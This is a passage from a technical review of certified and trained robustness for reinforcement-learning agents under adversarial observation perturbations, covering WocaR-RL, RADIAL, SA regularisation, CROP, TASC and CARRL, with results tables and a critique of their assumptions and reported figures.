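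The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees the true state and can make a perturbation of up to $\epsilon$ at every step. A real attacker may be able to perturb only ten steps in an episode, or may see the state late or only in part. As long as no single perturbation exceeds $\epsilon$, such an attacker can't do more harm than the theorem's attacker, so the computed value is still a valid lower bound. A mistake in these assumptions is therefore much less serious than a mistake in the assumptions about the policy.

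Lastly, $s$ must describe the situation fully enough that the next state depends only on $s$ and $a$. A single frame of Pong doesn't, because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Liang and colleagues trained their Atari agents without frame stacking, the usual practice of feeding in several recent frames together. Omitting it keeps an old perturbation from lingering in later observations, but a critic that sees only one frame can at best learn an average over the ball's possible directions.

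### Estimating the value from stored transitions

Computing the backup exactly requires the transition probabilities, which are usually unknown, and a table of all states, which is usually too large. WocaR-RL deals with both problems in the way ordinary Q-learning does. It trains an extra network, the worst-attack critic $Q_\phi$, on recorded transitions $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$. The training target for each is

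$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \min_{a \in \hat{A}(s_{t+1})} Q_\phi(s_{t+1}, a),$$

or just $r_t$ if the episode ended there. Training reduces the average squared difference between $y_t$ and $Q_\phi(s_t,a_t)$.

The agent collects this data without being attacked, which saves the environment steps that training an attacker would require. The attack enters only through the minimum, so the critic has to learn what follows an induced action from times when the agent took that action for another reason, usually exploration.

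WocaR-DQN uses three Q-networks. One estimates the ordinary values, a second (the robust network) chooses the actions, and the third is the worst-attack critic. The critic's update has four steps:

1. Compute bounds on the robust network's scores over the perturbation ball around $s_{t+1}$, using IBP.
2. Apply the interval test to these bounds to get $\hat{A}(s_{t+1})$.
3. Find the action in that set with the lowest value according to the critic.
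4. Compute $y_t$ from that value and take a gradient step on the critic.

Updating the critic doesn't change the set, as the contraction proof requires, because the set comes from the robust network. However, the robust network changes during training, so the critic's values always lag slightly behind the current policy. The pseudocode computes the ordinary Q-network's targets from a slowly updated copy of that network, a common way to stabilise training, but computes the critic's targets from the critic itself.

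In WocaR-PPO, the bounds on the mean action form a box, which contains too many actions to check individually. Liang and colleagues instead search it with 50 steps of gradient descent on the action to lower the critic's value. They report that 50 steps are enough to find a good solution, that the search takes 1.68 seconds per batch of 128, and that it accounts for 18% of training time. The last two figures are inconsistent. Two million training steps contain more than 15,000 batches of that size, so the searches would take over seven hours, but the whole training run for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, took 2.3 hours. The figures roughly agree if the 1.68 seconds cover one training iteration of about 2,000 steps.

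Nakanishi and colleagues do not use the action set. In one version of their method, they search the ball directly for the observation whose action has the lowest value, taking two gradient steps from a random start, and mix the result with uniform noise. If the search misses the worst observation, the estimate errs on the high side, whereas using a superset of the action set makes it err on the low side. Either error may be tolerable in training, but a guarantee requires an estimate that is not too high.

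### Where the guarantee lapses

The theorem guarantees that $\hat{Q}$ is a lower bound, but WocaR-RL computes $Q_\phi$, which is a fitted approximation to $\hat{Q}$. A small misfit can matter a great deal. If the critic differs from its own backup $\hat{\mathcal{T}}Q_\phi$ by at most $\delta$ in every state and action, the contraction property gives

$$\max_{s,a} |Q_\phi - \hat{Q}| \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

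With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mismatch of 0.1 therefore allows an error of 10. Training doesn't control $\delta$, because it reduces an average error over the recorded transitions, not the largest one. The critic is probably least accurate for actions the agent rarely takes, which may well be the ones an attacker wants to induce. The minimum also tends to select actions whose value the critic underestimates.

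With continuous actions, the gradient search over the box can get stuck, as in the lane-keeping example. If it stops at a value of 5 when the critic's true minimum is 2, the target is too high by $3\gamma$, and later backups pass the error to earlier states. Bounding the critic over the box would give a guaranteed lower limit on its minimum. Wendl and colleagues do something similar by passing a zonotope through the critic, which takes the extra computation described earlier. But a guaranteed limit applies only to the critic's values, which may be wrong.

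Liang and colleagues compared the critic's estimates during training with the reward their agents earned under the strongest attack available. The estimates and rewards followed the same trend for the simulated robots Walker2d and Ant. Their values can't be compared directly, because training normalises the rewards and the critic estimates a discounted total, while the episode rewards are undiscounted. The comparison supports using the critic to guide training, but it can't show whether the estimates are below the true worst case.

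The estimates can also diverge during training. When Nakanishi and colleagues added a worst-attack critic to soft actor-critic (SAC), a continuous-control method that reuses old data, training collapsed on all four of their main tasks as $\epsilon$ grew, even with tighter bounds than IBP. They suspect that the policy never learned to act well under perturbation, so the critic's estimates kept falling. Their version used five gradient steps instead of 50 to find the worst action. The result doesn't establish that the PPO and DQN versions fail in the same way.

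Liang and colleagues also leave some doubt about which set they used for PPO. They write in one appendix that they bounded the policy with IBP followed by backward substitution, and their pseudocode uses IBP. Either would give a superset. But in the implementation details, they write that they computed the policy bounds with PGD, the gradient search, and used convex relaxation (the family of methods that includes IBP and linear bounds) for a separate penalty that keeps the policy's output steady. The pseudocode instead computes that penalty with a noisy gradient search.

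If PGD produced the bounds, the lower-bound result doesn't apply. For an action with one coordinate, PGD would give an under-approximation of the set, and the exact fixed point would be an upper bound on the worst-case value. The robots in these experiments have three to eight action coordinates, so a box around the extremes PGD found may be neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, and its fixed point could be above or below the true value.

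The sentence in the implementation details most likely swaps the two methods. Nakanishi and colleagues, who ran the released code, describe WocaR-RL as computing the action bounds with IBP and then using PGD to search inside them. Liang and colleagues' DQN pseudocode also seems to swap two terms, because it attaches the worst-case weight to the ordinary value, whereas according to the main text a higher weight gives the worst-case value more influence on the policy. The released code should show which method produced the bounds behind the published PPO results. Even if that method was IBP, the published critic values are estimates, not certified lower bounds.

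## How is the set used to test or certify a trained policy?

One can test a trained policy by attacking it and measuring the reward it still collects, but the result depends heavily on the attack. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) lists a robust PPO agent that earned 3,649 without an attack, 3,607 under one attack and 650 under the strongest of six, and a seventh might lower the reward further. An over-approximation of the reachable-action set accounts for every permitted attack, so if it contains only $\pi(s)$, none of them can change the action in that state.

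### Certifying one action at a time

Zhang and colleagues used this guarantee to score a whole policy. Their score, the action certification rate, is the share of steps in a set of test episodes at which the bounds exclude every action except $\pi(s)$.

The rates below come from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), which introduced the training method CAR-DQN. SA-DQN is the robust DQN of Zhang and colleagues, and RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN are the DQN versions of RADIAL and WocaR-RL. All figures are for $\epsilon = 1/255$, and the returns were measured under a ten-step gradient attack.

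| Agent | Pong, rate | Pong, return | BankHeist, rate | BankHeist, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 0% | −21 | 0% | 22 |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | 0% | 21 | 0% | 966 |
| CAR-DQN, gradient search | 0% | 21 | 0% | 1,243 |
| SA-DQN, bounds | 100% | 21 | 99.1% | 1,232 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 89.8% | 21 | 98.2% | 1,342 |
| WocaR-DQN | 97.9% | 21 | 98.7% | 1,312 |
| CAR-DQN, bounds | 98.6% | 21 | 97.4% | 1,348 |

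A rate of zero can mean that the policy is fragile or just that the bounds are loose. On a third game, Freeway, two agents were trained with gradient search, and the one with the higher rate scored lower under attack. SA-DQN had 25% of its actions certified and scored 23.4, while CAR-DQN had none certified and scored 33.7.

A high rate also does not make a policy good, since a policy that always took the same action would have a rate of 100%. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on Freeway, SA-DQN had a rate of 100% and scored 30.0, while RADIAL-DQN had a rate of 99.8% and scored about 33.4 under attack. The rate also describes one trained network, not a training method. For SA-DQN on the game RoadRunner, Oikarinen and colleagues measured 60.2%, and the 2024 comparison found 81.9%.

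Some policy networks can be certified at a given state with one forward pass. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses a network whose outputs never change by more than the largest change in any input coordinate. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can then lower the best action's score by at most $\epsilon$ and raise a rival's by at most $\epsilon$, so no rival can overtake an action that leads by at least $2\epsilon$.

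In a deterministic environment, a rate of 100% also guarantees that an attack can't change the return. If the first action can't change, the agent reaches the same second state as it would without an attack, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. This is how Zhang and colleagues could guarantee their agent's return in the Pong episodes they tested. A rate of 99% doesn't give this guarantee, because ten actions in an episode of 1,000 steps could still change, and changing just one may send the agent into states that the test never visited.

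### Following the worst action greedily

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a test that does follow the agent off its usual path, the Greedy Worst-Case Reward. It runs the policy in a simulator and repeats three steps until the episode ends:

1. Bound the action scores over the ball around the true state, and keep the actions that pass the interval test.
2. Among those, take the action that the network scores lowest in the true state.
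3. Add the reward to the total and move to the next state.

The computation grows linearly with the length of the episode, but the total is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It can be too low because the interval test may keep a disastrous action that no observation triggers.

It can also be too high, because the action with the lowest score isn't always the one that does the most harm over several steps. This happens in the example of the robot on the path beside the drop if veering to the edge earns 0.9 instead of 1 and the robot has a third action, pausing, which earns 0.5 and leaves it where it is. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ordinary Q-values on the path are 10 for going straight on, 9.9 for veering and 9.5 for pausing. If the attacker can induce any action, the greedy test makes the robot pause at every step, and it collects a total reward of 50 over 100 steps. A real attacker would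 make it veer twice, for a total of 0.9.

The score is sometimes close to the return under attack and sometimes far from it. For RADIAL-DQN on BankHeist, the score was 1,344.5 and the return under a gradient attack was 1,349.5. For SA-DQN on RoadRunner, the score was 0 and the return under attack was 44,300. We can't determine from the two RoadRunner numbers whether the loose bounds included an action that no allowed observation triggers or the gradient attack missed a very damaging one.

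To measure the error introduced by the greedy shortcut, Oikarinen and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search over every sequence of possible actions. They used a small task, getting the first point in Freeway within 80 steps, and tried five perturbation sizes. The two methods agreed in every episode at three of the sizes and in 37 of 40 episodes at the other two. In the remaining three episodes, the greedy score was too optimistic. It can't be too pessimistic, because the exhaustive search includes the greedy path. Both methods used the same over-approximated action sets, so the comparison doesn't measure the error from loose bounds.

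### Searching every sequence

If the set contains $b$ actions at each of $T$ steps, there are $b^T$ sequences to try. With 18 actions, ten steps give about 3.6 trillion sequences. In Freeway, if the set contained all three actions at every step, 80 steps would give about $10^{38}$. The exhaustive search was possible only because most of the sets contained a single action.

The number of steps with more than one possible action therefore matters far more than the length of the episode. Suppose the set has two actions at $k$ steps and one everywhere else, which gives $2^k$ sequences. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a certification rate of 99% leaves ten open steps and about a thousand sequences, which a simulator can play out. A rate of 90% leaves 100 open steps and about $10^{30}$ sequences. (This assumes that the new branches have about as many open steps as the original path, which may be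 optimistic.)

The lowest return found is a guaranteed lower bound on the worst return only if the policy and the environment are both deterministic. Each action then leads to exactly one next state, so the search needs to try it only once. If an action can have several outcomes, the search has to follow all of them and weight them by their probabilities, because a single sampled outcome might be better than usual. Even in a deterministic environment, the result covers only the state where the search began.

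### Possible actions from random noise

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, made the search more practical and found the possible actions without bounding the network at all. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces each score by its average over many noisy copies of the observation:

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\, Q(s+\Delta, a), \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

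The smoothed policy takes the action with the highest average score over noisy copies of the observation. Shifting the observation by $\delta$ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with the noise scale $\sigma$, the old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the average can't change much, however erratic the network is.

To turn this into a set of actions, rank the actions by $\tilde{Q}$ in the true state and rescale each average to lie between 0 and 1, which gives $q_1 \ge q_2 \ge \dots$ The policy can't take an action ranked below the top $k$ if the perturbation is smaller than

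$$r_k = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_{k+1})\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and rescaled averages of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the second action becomes possible at a radius of about 0.029 and the third at about 0.084. For $\epsilon = 0.05$ the set therefore contains at most the first two.

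The search then builds up a certified return for one value of $\epsilon$ after another:

1. Play the episode without an attack. Its return is the certified return at $\epsilon = 0$.
2. At every state on the way, compute the radii and put the alternative actions in a queue, ordered by the radius at which each becomes possible.
3. Take the action with the smallest radius from the queue, raise $\epsilon$ to that radius, and play out the new branch. Add the alternatives found there to the queue, or play them out at once if they are already possible.
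4. Record the lowest return among all branches so far as the certified return at this $\epsilon$, and go back to step 3.

One run gives the certified return as a step function of $\epsilon$. The search saves time by pruning branches and storing results for states it has already explored.

The certificate applies to the smoothed policy, not to the original network. The averages are estimated from random samples, so each radius holds only with a chosen probability, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of states in the tree. CROP also has to estimate the range of the Q-values before rescaling them. It clips any Q-value outside that range, so the guarantee is for the clipped network.

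CROP's certificates differ from those based on IBP mainly in measuring the perturbation by its $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 1/255 moves it $84/255$, or about 0.33. On Pong, Wu and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03. With $\sigma = 0.03$, a radius of 0.33 would need a gap of 22 standard deviations between the two terms in the formula, but even $q_1 = 0.999$ and $q_2 = 0.001$ give only 6.2. The certified radii on Pong are therefore far too small to cover the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1/255. On Freeway, where the robust agents still play well with $\sigma = 1$, a gap of 0.66 is enough.

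Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods in four environments. On Freeway, RADIAL had the highest certified returns, followed by SA-DQN trained with bounds. On Pong, the SA-DQN agent came first, but no method had a certified return above zero except at small $\sigma$ and over a narrow range of $\epsilon$. Over a wide range of $\epsilon$, some certified returns exactly matched the return under a gradient attack. The true worst return lies between the certified and attacked returns, so where they matched, the search had found it. Some agents with identical attacked returns had very different certified returns.

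### Searching for a crash

A narrower safety test measures how large $\epsilon$ can be before an attacker can force the agent into an unsafe state. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) does this with a tree search called TASC, which rejects a value of $\epsilon$ as soon as it finds one unsafe state.

TASC was tested on a simulated driver made of two networks. One estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from an image, and the other scores the actions from those estimates. TASC first uses a verifier such as α,β-CROWN to enclose the position estimates in a box, then bounds the action scores over that box to find the possible actions. It works through increasing values of $\epsilon$ and, at each new value, explores only the branches that have just become possible.

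If the action sets are over-approximations, TASC never reports a safe $\epsilon$ that is too large, though a spurious action can make a safe driver look unsafe. If the sets are exact, the reported value is too small by at most one step in the list.

The search looked 5, 10 or 15 steps ahead and could visit at most 500 states. At ten steps it explored less than 0.01% of the full tree. With five actions per step, the usual number in this simulator, the full tree has about 12 million nodes, so the 500-state limit alone would have kept the share that low. It is more encouraging that the search rarely hit the limit, although it also ends early if it finds a crash early. The search found no meaningful safe $\epsilon$ for either the ordinary driver or one trained on gradient attacks.

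### Certifying the return without a tree

Neither tree search works for continuous actions, where every state has infinitely many branches. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead certifies the total reward directly, and its tests include a version of the mountain car with continuous actions. CROP contains a method of the same kind that shows how this works. It adds noise to every observation and plays many episodes without an attack. The median return under attack is then at least as high as the return at the percentile

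$$p' = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the unattacked episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps. With $\sigma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 400 steps, $p'$ is about 2.3%. So if 97.7% of the noisy episodes return at least 15, the median return under attack is also at least 15. The factor $\sqrt{H}$ weakens the certificate as episodes get longer.

Most recent work on certified returns has followed this route and doesn't compute a set of actions. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have higher certified returns and uses Policy Smoothing to compute them. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the approach to people who care about bad outcomes more than about the average. They measure a random return $X$ by

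$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right], \qquad \beta < 0.$$

With $\beta = -0.2$, a policy that always returns 10 has a value of 10. A policy that returns 0 or 20 with equal probability has the same average return but a value of only about 3.4.

Li and colleagues find a lower bound by searching for the lowest value among all probability distributions over episodes that are close enough to the unattacked one. This reduces to an optimisation over two numbers, which they solve using sampled episodes. The bound holds with 99% confidence, and the environment can be random.

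Li and colleagues assume a weaker attacker than the rest of the literature on reachable actions, because their $\epsilon$ limits the total perturbation over an episode. Shifting each of 200 observations by 0.1 gives a total of about 1.4 in the $\ell_2$ norm, and their Lunar Lander tests go no higher than $\epsilon = 1$. Their derivation also assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. They justify this by noting that the first perturbation affects everything after it, but that doesn't prove that spreading the perturbation over several steps can't do more harm.

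In Lunar Lander, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a machine maintenance problem, risk-averse training generally raised the certified values, especially for large budgets, but too much caution lowered them again. In the maintenance problem, a cautious agent repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, which Li and colleagues think makes its decisions steadier. The reachable-action set suggests a somewhat different reason. Both actions are possible within $\epsilon$ of the repair threshold, so repairing earlier moves this zone, without narrowing it, away from the point of breakdown, where a wrong decision has worse consequences.

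All these tests need a value of $\epsilon$, and a sensible value for one environment can be useless in another. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) therefore derives perturbation limits from the loss of return a user will tolerate. These limits vary with the state and differ between coordinates. In its experiments, the actual loss generally stayed near the chosen tolerance. This makes the method a good way to choose a fair test, but it does not certify the policy.

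### While the agent is running

At deployment, the true state $s$ is unknown but lies within $\epsilon$ of the observation $\tilde{s}$, and the attacker could have replaced $s$ with any state within $\epsilon$ of it. By the triangle inequality, all of these possible replacements lie within $2\epsilon$ of $\tilde{s}$. The bounds on the network's output must therefore hold over the ball of radius $2\epsilon$ around $\tilde{s}$ to guarantee that they cover every action the attacker could have induced.

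For example, with $\epsilon = 1$, the controller that brakes below 10 metres might receive a reading of 11.5. It accelerates for every reading within 1 metre of that. But the true distance might be 10.5, in which case the attacker could have shown 9.5 and made the car brake. Checking the ball of radius 1 around the reading therefore misses braking, while checking the ball of radius 2, from 9.5 to 13.5, finds it.

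The smaller ball is still enough to check that the perturbation hasn't changed the agent's current action. If the policy takes the same action everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the observation, it takes that action at the true state too. A different perturbation might still have changed the action. The larger ball matters for working out where an attacker could have steered the agent, but it makes the bounds looser.

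CARRL, the defence by Everett and colleagues that picks the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value, also needs only the smaller ball, because it covers only the possible true states. It was an early attempt to use network bounds to choose actions during deployment. In CartPole, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.075$ cut an ordinary DQN's score from 200 to 105, and CARRL, allowing for errors of up to 0.1, restored it to 200. Computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds. In a collision-avoidance task, tighter bounds from linear programming led to the same action as the looser bounds more than 99% of the time for errors below 0.1.

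CARRL also limits how much worse its chosen action can be than the best action in the true state. The difference in Q-value is at most the highest upper bound for any action minus the lower bound for the chosen action. This limit is only as accurate as the Q-network, and an ordinary Q-network estimates returns as if no attack will follow.

Allowing for overly large errors makes the agent too cautious. In the collision-avoidance task, at the largest allowance shown, it moved away from the moving obstacle and never reached its goal. On Pong, where the attacker moved the ball by up to seven pixels, the score peaked when the allowance roughly matched the attack and fell at larger allowances.

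Wu and colleagues certified CARRL and eight other methods, but considered CARRL suitable only for environments with few inputs. In their own Pong experiments, Everett and colleagues ran the network once for each possible position of the ball instead of bounding it. Later defences such as RADIAL and WocaR-RL compute the bounds during training, so the deployed agent needs only an ordinary forward pass.

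## Does training with the set make policies robust?

Training can limit the damage an attacker does by shrinking the reachable-action set, so that a perturbation changes the action less, or by leading the agent into situations where even the worst action in the set does little harm. Suppose a robot walks 0.3 metres from the drop on a ledge 2 metres wide, and an attacker can make it drift up to 0.5 metres sideways. The robot could fall. Reducing the drift to 0.2 metres would keep it safe, and so would walking 0.6 metres from the drop. But if the attacker could make it drift 3 metres, no position on the ledge would be safe, so training would have to reduce the drift first.

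### Penalising changes in the action

The state-adversarial (SA) regulariser, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, deals only with the size of the set. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for the largest change in the policy's output within the perturbation ball. For a PPO policy that outputs the mean $\mu(s)$ of a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

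$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} (\mu(\tilde{s})-\mu(s))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu(\tilde{s})-\mu(s)),$$

where the sum runs over the states the agent visited in training. If the action is a single number, each term is half the squared distance, in standard deviations, from the intended action to the farthest reachable one.

The maximum has no simple formula, and an ordinary gradient search can't start from $\tilde{s} = s$, because the gradient there is zero. Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds random noise to the gradient steps, and the other minimises an upper limit on the maximum, computed from network bounds.

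For a DQN, the penalty for each state is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)}\, \max_{a \ne a^*} \big(Q(\tilde{s},a) - Q(\tilde{s},a^*)\big),\; -c\Big\},$$

where $a^*$ is the action the policy takes in the true state and $c$ is a small margin. The penalty stops falling once $a^*$ leads every rival by at least $c$ throughout the ball, at which point the set contains only $a^*$.

The regulariser clearly helped in the 2020 tests on simulated robots. The table shows the lowest return under any of five attacks.

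| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 733 | 914 | 884 |
| SA, network bounds | 1,224 | 2,076 | 4,690 |
| SA, noisy gradient search | 1,403 | 2,468 | 6,074 |

Training directly on attacked observations worked poorly. A Hopper agent attacked on half its training steps later scored 174 without any attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO.

### Weighting the overlap by value

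The SA penalty takes no account of whether the other action would be any worse. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, does. Let $a$ be the action taken and $D(y) = \max(0, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y))$ the value lost by switching to $y$. With $u_y$ as the upper bound on the score of $y$ and $l_a$ as the lower bound on the score of $a$, the DQN version adds the loss

$$\sum_y D(y)\, \max\big(0,\; u_y - l_a + 0.5\, D(y)\big).$$

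The first factor makes the penalty for overlap large when $y$ is a bad action and small when it is nearly as good as $a$. The second factor measures how far the two score intervals overlap, plus a safety margin. Without the margin, it would reach zero when $u_y = l_a$, and the interval test excludes $y$ once $u_y < l_a$.

Suppose the bounds put each of three scores within 4 of its value in the true state.

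| Action | Score | Bounds | Overlap | RADIAL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken | 10 | [6, 14] | | |
| Nearly as good | 9.8 | [5.8, 13.8] | 7.8 | 0.2 × 7.9 = 1.58 |
| Bad | 4 | [0, 8] | 2 | 6 × 5 = 30 |

An SA penalty computed from the same intervals would equal the larger overlap, 7.8. Training would mainly reduce the overlap for the second action, which barely lowers the agent's return, while RADIAL concentrates on the third.

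For continuous actions, RADIAL-PPO instead minimises an upper bound on the PPO loss under perturbation. The bound uses the lowest probability that any observation in the ball could give a sampled action if that action turned out better than average, and the highest if it turned out worse.

The weights $D(y)$ come from the ordinary Q-function, which measures an action's value when no attack follows. In the earlier example of the robot beside the drop, veering to the edge has the same ordinary value as going straight on. RADIAL would therefore give veering a weight of zero, even though veering is the first half of the attacker's plan.

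A policy that does well under a gradient attack may still do badly against an attacker that plans over many steps. On the Atari game RoadRunner at $\epsilon = 3/255$, Oikarinen and colleagues measured returns under a gradient attack of 39,560 for RADIAL-DQN and 20,170 for SA-DQN. When Liang and colleagues trained their own copies and attacked them with PA-AD, a learned attacker that plans over many steps, the returns were 1,290 for RADIAL-DQN and 5,516 for SA-DQN.

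### The WocaR-RL losses

WocaR-RL combines a regulariser with the worst-attack critic $Q_\phi$. The policy minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \kappa_{\mathrm{wst}} L_{\mathrm{wst}} + \kappa_{\mathrm{reg}} L_{\mathrm{reg}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss and the $\kappa$ factors are weights. The other two losses, averaged over $N$ recorded states, are

$$L_{\mathrm{wst}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, Q_\phi(s_t,a),$$

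$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t w(s_t) \max_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s_t)} \mathrm{Dist}\big(\pi(s_t), \pi(\tilde{s})\big).$$

The first favours actions that leave the agent well placed if an attack follows. In the ledge example, it would reward walking farther from the drop. The second is the SA regulariser with a weight for each state, $w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$. Where all actions are about equally good, the weight is near zero and training hardly penalises a change of action.

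WocaR-PPO adds $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}} Q_\phi$ to the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average. PPO has no ordinary Q-network, so the state weight is instead the state's ordinary value minus the lowest value of $Q_\phi$ in that state. Liang and colleagues gradually raised both $\epsilon$ and $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$, taking $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ from 0 to 0.8 on three robots and from 0 to 0.5 on the four-legged Ant, so the agent learns the task before the worst case carries much weight.

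### What the 2022 tests found

Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-PPO with SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) and PA-ATLA. ATLA and PA-ATLA both train the agent and an attacker in turn, but PA-ATLA uses the stronger PA-AD attacker. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any attack they tried.

| Method | HalfCheetah, $\epsilon = 0.15$ | Hopper, $\epsilon = 0.075$ | Walker2d, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Ant, $\epsilon = 0.15$ |
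|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 / −660 | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 / 2,512 | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 / 2,674 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
| ATLA-PPO | 6,157 / 2,576 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 6,289 / 3,840 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
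| WocaR-PPO | 6,032 / 4,269 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR-PPO had the highest return under attack on all four robots. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the strongest attack reduced its return by 29%.

WocaR-DQN also scored highest under PA-AD on all four Atari games at $\epsilon = 3/255$, but some of those scores were low. On RoadRunner it scored 8,239, less than a fifth of the 44,156 it earned without an attack.

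WocaR-PPO also trained faster than the other methods on Hopper and Ant. On Hopper it took 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for SA-PPO, 3.2 for RADIAL-PPO, 5.2 for PA-ATLA and 5.6 for ATLA. On Ant it took 8.7 hours and the others took between 8.9 and 12.8, although the text beside that table gives WocaR-PPO's time as only 4 hours. On Atari, WocaR-DQN took 18 hours, RADIAL-DQN 17 and SA-DQN 35.

To find out which parts of their method mattered, Liang and colleagues removed them one at a time. Returns under attack fell without the state weights or without the whole regulariser. But the version without the regulariser still beat the ATLA agents, which do use one. They concluded that the worst-case loss made the "decisive contribution" to robustness. They published these results only as charts.

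### The same methods against 2,328 attackers

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues tested that conclusion much harder. They trained every method on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d for two million steps, with the same network of two 64-unit layers, and then attacked each agent in three ways:

- **Robust Sarsa (RS)** learns a Q-function for the agent and follows its gradient to a harmful observation.
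- **SA-RL** trains a second policy that outputs the perturbation directly.
- **PA-AD** trains an attacker to choose a direction in which to push the action, then searches for an observation that produces it.

Learned attacks can fail because of poor settings, which makes the agent look safer than it is. Andam and colleagues therefore tried 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, or 2,328 attackers per method and environment. Each attacker played 1,000 episodes, and the whole evaluation took about 33,000 processor-hours. By comparison, Liang and colleagues had trained 100 attackers for each of the two reinforcement-learning methods and 30 for RS.

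The table shows the lowest return across the three kinds of attack. Each figure is an average over the middle half of the episodes.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL's worst-case loss alone | −88.8 | 595.9 | 184.9 |
| Worst-case loss and SA | 4,396.7 | 1,150.7 | 4,444.1 |
| RADIAL alone | 4,028.1 | 858.6 | 543.3 |
| RADIAL and SA | 4,613.6 | 1,053.6 | 3,977.2 |
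| SA alone | 3,795.7 | 1,128.5 | 400.9 |

Andam and colleagues label the first row "WocaR-RL", but the 2022 method always included a regulariser, so the second row is its counterpart. The first row's results, including the collapse to −88.8, are for only one component of the published method. The combined version scored slightly higher than the original on HalfCheetah (4,397 against 4,269) and much higher on Walker2d (4,444 against 2,722), but less than half as much on Hopper (1,151 against 2,390). We can't tell how much of these differences comes from the attackers, because the networks also differ and the 2026 paper mentions no state weights.

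The first row contradicts the 2022 ablation. If the worst-case loss were decisive, it should provide much of the robustness alone, but here it provided almost none. The older comparison was also a weak test of that claim. Beating ATLA without a regulariser shows that the worst-case loss can compete with a learned attacker, but a direct test would compare the worst-case loss alone, the regulariser alone and the two together.

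In the 2026 table, adding the regulariser to the worst-case loss raised the lowest return by 4,486 on HalfCheetah, 555 on Hopper and 4,259 on Walker2d. Adding the worst-case loss to the regulariser raised it by 601, 22 and 4,043 on the same robots. The regulariser therefore contributed more on every robot, but on Walker2d neither worked alone.

The Walker2d figure for SA alone may be too low. Andam and colleagues tried regulariser weights only up to 0.1, while Zhang and colleagues had tried weights up to 1.0 and obtained returns above 2,000 under attack, although the two implementations may scale the penalty differently. The selection procedure could also have favoured weak regularisation, because it first picked agents by their return without an attack. The SA agent it picked for Walker2d had a return of 6,129 without an attack, and its returns under attack varied widely between episodes,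 with standard deviations of about 1,700 to 2,100. Each entry in the table describes one chosen agent, so it doesn't show how often a method produces a robust one.

The evaluation is more conclusive about how to test robustness. Liang and colleagues regarded PA-AD as the strongest existing attack, and it had produced the lowest return for most of their robust agents. In 2026 it did so in only 3 of the 24 combinations of method and robot, while RS, which needs the least computation of the three attacks, did so in 13. Testing with PA-AD alone would often have overestimated an agent's robustness.

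WocaR-RL's shorter training time compared with SA did not reappear either. In 2026, training took 2.2 hours with SA alone, 2.5 with the worst-case loss alone and 2.8 with both, which is the order one would expect given the extra critic.

### Why the worst-case loss needs a small set

Andam and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for combining the losses. Let $G$ be the return a policy $\pi$ loses to the strongest attacker, and let $T$ be the average shift in its action probabilities under that attack. For WocaR-RL they prove

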